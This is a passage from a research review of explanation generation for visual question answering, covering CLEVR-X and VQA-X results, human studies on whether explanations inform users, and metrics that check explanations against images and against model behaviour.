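ILLUME was designed mainly to train a model with far fewer written explanations. The model produces several explanations for each question, a person marks the ones that fit, and the model trains on those. This repeats until the results stop improving. For the tests on existing datasets, the team replaced the person with a program that approved any explanation with a ROUGE-L of at least 70 out of 100 against a reference. This is a weak check on CLEVR-X, where a false explanation can easily score that high.

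The explanations got worse on CLEVR-X, although they had improved for eight rounds on VQA-X. BLEU-4 on the CLEVR-X validation set fell from 25.4 before training to 12.1 after one round and 7.0 after two, and ROUGE-L fell from 59.4 to 29.6. The number of approved sentences also dropped, from 3,342 in the first round to 1,642 in the second.

MAGMA could reproduce CLEVR-X explanations almost word for word after training on the full set of references, but it did not improve after training on a few thousand approved sentences of its own. Brack and colleagues concluded that language models seemed unable to learn logical reasoning from a few examples, and that it may be a mistake to treat such reasoning purely as text generation. Their conclusion was based on models from around 2022 and has little bearing on what current models can do. The high scores after full training may not reflect reasoning,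 since a model can learn a fixed template from many examples of it.

They recommended methods based on formal logic instead. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes such a system for CLEVR. An object detector turns the picture into a list of facts, such as each object's colour, shape and position, and logical rules derive the answer from them. Other researchers have added a component that explains the answers. The CLEVR-X generator also takes its explanations from a list of objects, but a system of this kind has to build the list from the picture and can get it wrong.

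### A failed replication

The Bielefeld team had also planned to use PJ-X on CLEVR-X. They report in a footnote to *The Illusion of Competence* that they could not replicate the 2022 results, and that Salewski and his co-authors could not provide the model's outputs. They therefore used PJ-X only for VQA-X.

The footnote does not describe what went wrong. Old software may have caused the failure, because the team mentions problems with old software in PJ-X and several similar models, so it is weak evidence that the published scores are wrong. But those scores come from one team's best version of each model, and other researchers have no saved explanations to check them against.

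### Current models

No model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published CLEVR-X explanation score. Recent research on explanations has turned to other datasets. For example, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses e-SNLI-VE and A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, to compare explanations written before the answer with those written after it.

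Researchers still use CLEVR itself, but to test answers rather than explanations. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of its counting questions into harder ones, such as asking for the difference between two counts. Without extra training, the small open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-O-7B answered 37.5% and 32.4% of these correctly. Training on questions and answers from CLEVR scenes raised accuracy to 93.7% and 87.7%. Training the models to write both counts before answering raised it further, to 95.4% and 92.0%. Writing the same counts after the answer helped less.

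Most of the improvement came from training on CLEVR-style questions. A high score from a model trained on CLEVR-X could likewise come largely from training on its narrow range of scenes and sentences, so it would be useful to also test current models without that training.

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 462 questions about CLEVR scenes, before and after degrading the images or the questions. Performance dropped most on attribute and counting questions. Adding black and white specks to the images made Qwen2.5-VL-7B fail on 40.9% of the attribute questions it had previously answered correctly.

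The nearest evidence for the strongest models comes from *CueClash* (2026), which tests 3D spatial relations but does not use CLEVR. Frontier models answered 76% to 86% of its questions correctly at a low reasoning setting. They tended to answer based on where objects appear in the image, even when this differs from where the objects are in the scene. Giving the models a map from above or a list of coordinates removed most of this tendency. The same weakness could lead to false explanations on CLEVR-X, where "behind" and "right of" refer to positions on the ground.

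## Whether explanations inform users and fit the image

Scoring an explanation against reference explanations doesn't show whether it helps the person reading it. Two experiments tested this on people, and their results seem to conflict. In a 2018 experiment with VQA-X, explanations helped people tell when a model was wrong, but in a 2024 experiment with VQA-X and CLEVR-X, they led people to think better of models that had just given wrong answers.

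### Guessing whether a model was right

Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether a model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's answer. The model had answered half of the questions correctly, so random guesses would be right about 50% of the time. The team ran the test on VQA-X and on its companion dataset of human activities.

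| Explanation shown | VQA-X (% correct guesses) | Activities (% correct guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| From PJ-X trained on captions | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| From PJ-X without attention (text only) | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| From the full PJ-X (text and attention map) | 70.0 | 80.5 |

On VQA-X, the full model's explanations, which combine a sentence with a map highlighting part of the image, raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%. The text-only version raised it by just four points, to 61.5%, so the map probably accounts for a good part of the gain. On the activities, text alone raised accuracy by 25 points.

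### The greyscale study

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Judith Sieker and her colleagues at Bielefeld tested whether explanations would help people find a fault the researchers had introduced into their models. They trained the models on colour images, then ran them on either colour images or greyscale versions that simulated a broken camera. Participants always saw the images in colour and were not told that the models sometimes received them in greyscale.

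One of the models, NLX-GPT, combines the CLIP image encoder with a small version of GPT-2. Uni-NLX has the same architecture, but its developers trained it on several explanation datasets at once. The team tested both models on CLEVR-X and used NLX-GPT and PJ-X for VQA-X.

The study had 128 items, 32 for each pairing of model and dataset. Half of each set came from colour input and half from greyscale. Each model answered all its questions correctly with colour input and incorrectly with greyscale, so the missing colour very likely caused the errors.

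The 160 participants rated 32 items each. Half saw only the model's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. They rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall.

All average ratings for the greyscale items were higher in the group that saw explanations. If the explanations had exposed the fault, that group should have rated colour recognition as low as the other group did, or lower. Each cell below gives the mean without explanations, then the mean with them.

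| Model and dataset | Colours | Shapes | Materials | Scene | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.94 → 2.62 | 1.97 → 2.61 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 2.11 → 2.82 | 2.16 → 2.61 | 1.91 → 2.21 |
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.71 → 2.32 | 1.87 → 2.29 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.74 → 2.32 | 1.83 → 2.23 | 1.60 → 1.88 |

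All five increases were statistically significant when the team pooled results across the models. The tests treated every rating as independent, although each participant gave many, so they somewhat overstate the significance.

One CLEVR-X item suggests why the fault was hard to see. The question was "Are there more large yellow shiny objects than metal things?" Given the greyscale image, NLX-GPT answered "yes" and explained that there was a large yellow shiny cylinder, along with two metal spheres and a metal cube. The image showed no colour, so the model probably took "yellow" from the question. The explanation does not support the answer, since it lists more metal things than yellow ones. But its wording about colour is as confident as a working model's would be.

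Participants correctly marked the greyscale answers as wrong 88% of the time without explanations and 90% of the time with them. They also noticed that the explanations did not fit the pictures. On CLEVR-X, they rated the match between explanation and image at 1.53 for NLX-GPT and 1.74 for Uni-NLX, compared with 4.53 and 4.59 for the colour items. BERTScore was almost the same for both kinds of item, so it did not reflect this difference in fit.

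The "illusion" in the title is therefore modest. Explanations made bad systems seem slightly more competent, but their competence ratings stayed well below the midpoint of the scale.

Some of the increase was also justified, because a model can still recognise shapes in a greyscale image, and an explanation that names them correctly is fair evidence that it does. For NLX-GPT on CLEVR-X, explanations raised the shape rating by 0.87 but the colour rating by only 0.24. Its colour rating was 0.31 below the average of its ratings for shapes, materials and scene without explanations, and 0.80 below with them. This was the clearest sign in the study that explanations helped people locate the fault. The gap also widened for Uni-NLX, from 0.35 to 0.50, but it narrowed for both models on VQA-X. Sieker's team called the evidence weak overall.

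The fault may have been easier to locate in CLEVR-X because 59 of its 64 questions in the study mentioned colour, compared with 3 of the 64 from VQA-X. But both groups read the same questions, so the wording alone cannot explain why the gap widened when explanations were added.

The colour items don't support the paper's further conclusion that explanations make a system look more competent whether or not it performs well. Averaged over the four pairings, competence ratings for these correct answers fell from 4.48 to 4.29 when participants saw explanations. Most of the fall came from PJ-X, which dropped from 4.50 to 3.71, so a poor explanation can evidently lower a system's rating even when its answer is right. The appendix presents the significant difference in these ratings as further support for the conclusion, although the averages moved in the opposite direction.

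Another limitation is that each participant saw a mixture of models, datasets and colour conditions. The team did this so that people would not get used to one kind of item, but it also prevented them from learning one system's behaviour the way a regular user would. Someone who repeatedly saw the same model fail on colour questions might well work out what was wrong.

### Why both results can be right

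The two experiments probably conflict less than they seem to, because participants had different information. This is an interpretation, since neither team tested it.

In the 2018 study, participants knew the correct answer and had to work out whether the model had given it. An explanation often reveals the model's answer. Suppose the question is whether a meal is healthy and the correct answer is "no". If the explanation says that the plate is full of vegetables, the model must have answered "yes", so it was wrong. PJ-X was well suited to this test because its explanations tended to agree with its answers even when the answers were wrong, as with the supposed vacuum cleaner.

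In the 2024 study, participants could see the model's answer, and about nine in ten judgments correctly identified the greyscale answers as wrong, so the explanation wasn't needed to reveal the mistake. It could only help participants with the harder task of identifying which ability had failed, but a fluent sentence about objects and colours seems to have made them judge the model more favourably.

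The 2018 result is therefore most relevant to a developer checking a model against questions with known answers. An ordinary user usually asks a question because they don't know the answer, and a blind user may not be able to check the picture either.

### Checking explanations against the image

*Believing without Seeing* deals with users who cannot see the image. It uses two scores to evaluate explanations, and neither needs a reference explanation. The first, Visual Fidelity, measures how much of an explanation is true of the image. A language model turns the explanation's visual details into yes/no questions, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

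The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer more than the alternatives. A program masks any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total support.

In one example, a model had to say what time of day a photograph showed. It wrongly answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that it said suggested the sun was at its peak. The shadows did not suggest this, and the explanation scored 0.50 on Visual Fidelity. The explanation mentioned the clock but not the time on it, so it also supported the correct answer, "afternoon" (0.72, against 0.98 for "noon"), and it scored 0.57 on Contrastiveness.

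The researchers then asked people to use only the question, the model's answer and the explanation to judge whether the answer was correct. For each version of the test, 30 people gave 300 judgments per dataset. On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone, and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Showing a random number instead did not give the same benefit.

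These figures leave out "unsure" responses. Every participant saw an explanation, so the figures show the value of the scores rather than of the explanations. Visual Fidelity gives the user a second check from a model that has access to the image, and it is only as good as that model. The scores were also less informative on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The product was on average only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.301 on A-OKVQA. The researchers attribute this mainly to VizWiz marking some valid answers as wrong.

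Longer explanations need more detailed checks, because a model can misdescribe the image in one step and still reach the right answer. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate the steps that describe the image from the steps that reason about it, and use other models to check each description. They also compare the method's results with human judgments. They use "visual faithfulness" to mean agreement with the image, which is also what "faithful" means in FM's name.

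*VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, October 2026) applies a similar idea in a metric for captions. The metric splits a caption into small claims, such as "red cup" or "cup left of bowl", and locates the relevant part of the image for each. It then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 by comparing a model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to it. The caption's overall score is the average over its claims.

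To check the metric, the team collected human ratings of 600 image-text pairs containing 8,735 claims. The larger version of VisExMEM had an average rank correlation of 0.547 with human ratings of whole captions and 0.449 with those of single claims. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.667 and 0.647 when the team had it follow similar steps. These correlations are all well above the weak ones in e-ViL, but judging a caption is a different task from judging whether an explanation justifies an answer.

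The claim scores are more useful than the average for catching a single mistake. Suppose an explanation makes six claims about a cyan cylinder and a purple ball, and only "right of" is false. If each claim were scored correctly, the false claim would score 0, but the average would be 0.83.

VisExMEM also writes an explanation of its own score. Three annotators rated these explanations on 300 pairs at an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, but found unsupported content in 10.3% of them. The model writes the explanation after reaching its verdict on each claim, so it is based on the verdicts that produced the score. It is still unknown why the model reached a given verdict.

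### Checking explanations against the model

An explanation can describe the image accurately and still have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. People cannot judge whether the two are connected by reading the explanation, so researchers have to change the model or its input and see what happens.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), an early attempt to measure the faithfulness of explanations, tests e-UG, the best model in e-ViL. Its main measure estimates how much each word of the question and each part of the image contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. Two other measures record how the model's confidence in its answer changes when it receives only the inputs that mattered most for the explanation, or when those inputs are removed.

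Ambsdorf tested the measures by changing what the explaining part of e-UG received. Normally it gets the question, the answer and the internal features that the answering part computes. He expected explanations to become more faithful when the explaining part had only those features, and less faithful when it had only the question and the answer.

As expected, the similarity for the text input on e-SNLI-VE rose from 0.52 to 0.65 with only the features and fell to 0.45 without them. On VQA-X, it fell from 0.64 in both cases, to 0.49 with only the features and to 0.60 without them. The measures barely correlated with one another on single examples. No human raters took part, and the mixed results give little reason to rely on any one of the measures.

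His comparison with the usual metrics has held up better. In one version of the model, the explaining part did not receive the answering part's features, so it had no access to the image or to how the answer was produced. Yet this version had a METEOR score of 21.6 on VQA-X, compared with 20.6 for the normal version he trained, and the two were almost equal on e-SNLI-VE. These metrics could not distinguish an explanation based on the model's processing from one made up afterwards to suit the answer. A reader could tell the difference, though, because the version without the features added details that were not in the picture.

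Another approach is to make small changes to the question or image that should not matter. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, reworded questions and removed objects from images, and found that models' explanations often contradicted their earlier ones or the picture. Adding background knowledge to the question reduced the problem for reworded questions. The team measured the effects with automatic scores and no human raters. Some of the drop in scores after image edits may be unavoidable, because the human-written explanations mentioned the removed objects.

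Inconsistency suggests that an explanation may be unfaithful, but does not prove it. If a trivial change of wording changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation should change too.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) use a more direct test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They edit the image to change a feature cited in the model's explanation, then ask the question again. For example, if the explanation for "doctor" cites a stethoscope, they might replace it with headphones. The model passes if its new answer fits the edited image and its new explanation reflects the change.

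Across 120 examples, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would mean passing every time. Language models did the judging. When a different model judged and also chose the features to edit, Gemini's score fell to 0.555, about as low as the scores of two of the smaller models.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reverses the order. The researchers first remove an object from the image, whether or not the model has mentioned it, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. They then check whether the explanations mention the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

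The size of the shift matters because a test that counts only changed answers is too easy to pass. If removing an object changes the answer in 10% of cases and the explanation omits the object in half of those, the model still scores 95%.

The team tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of images. The explanations did not reliably show what had influenced the answer. Some left out an object whose removal caused a large shift, while others mentioned one that hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer matched the shifts more closely than reasoning written before it. This partly supports the order that PJ-X uses, though it is surprising, since reasoning that comes first can influence the answer.

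People checked the edits and the detection of mentions, but not faithfulness itself. In a sample of 141 cases, the researchers found that the edit and its description were correct in 88%, and that in 92% the program had correctly judged whether the explanation mentioned the object. Even a perfect result would be limited, because an explanation can name the object that decided the answer and still be wrong about why it mattered.
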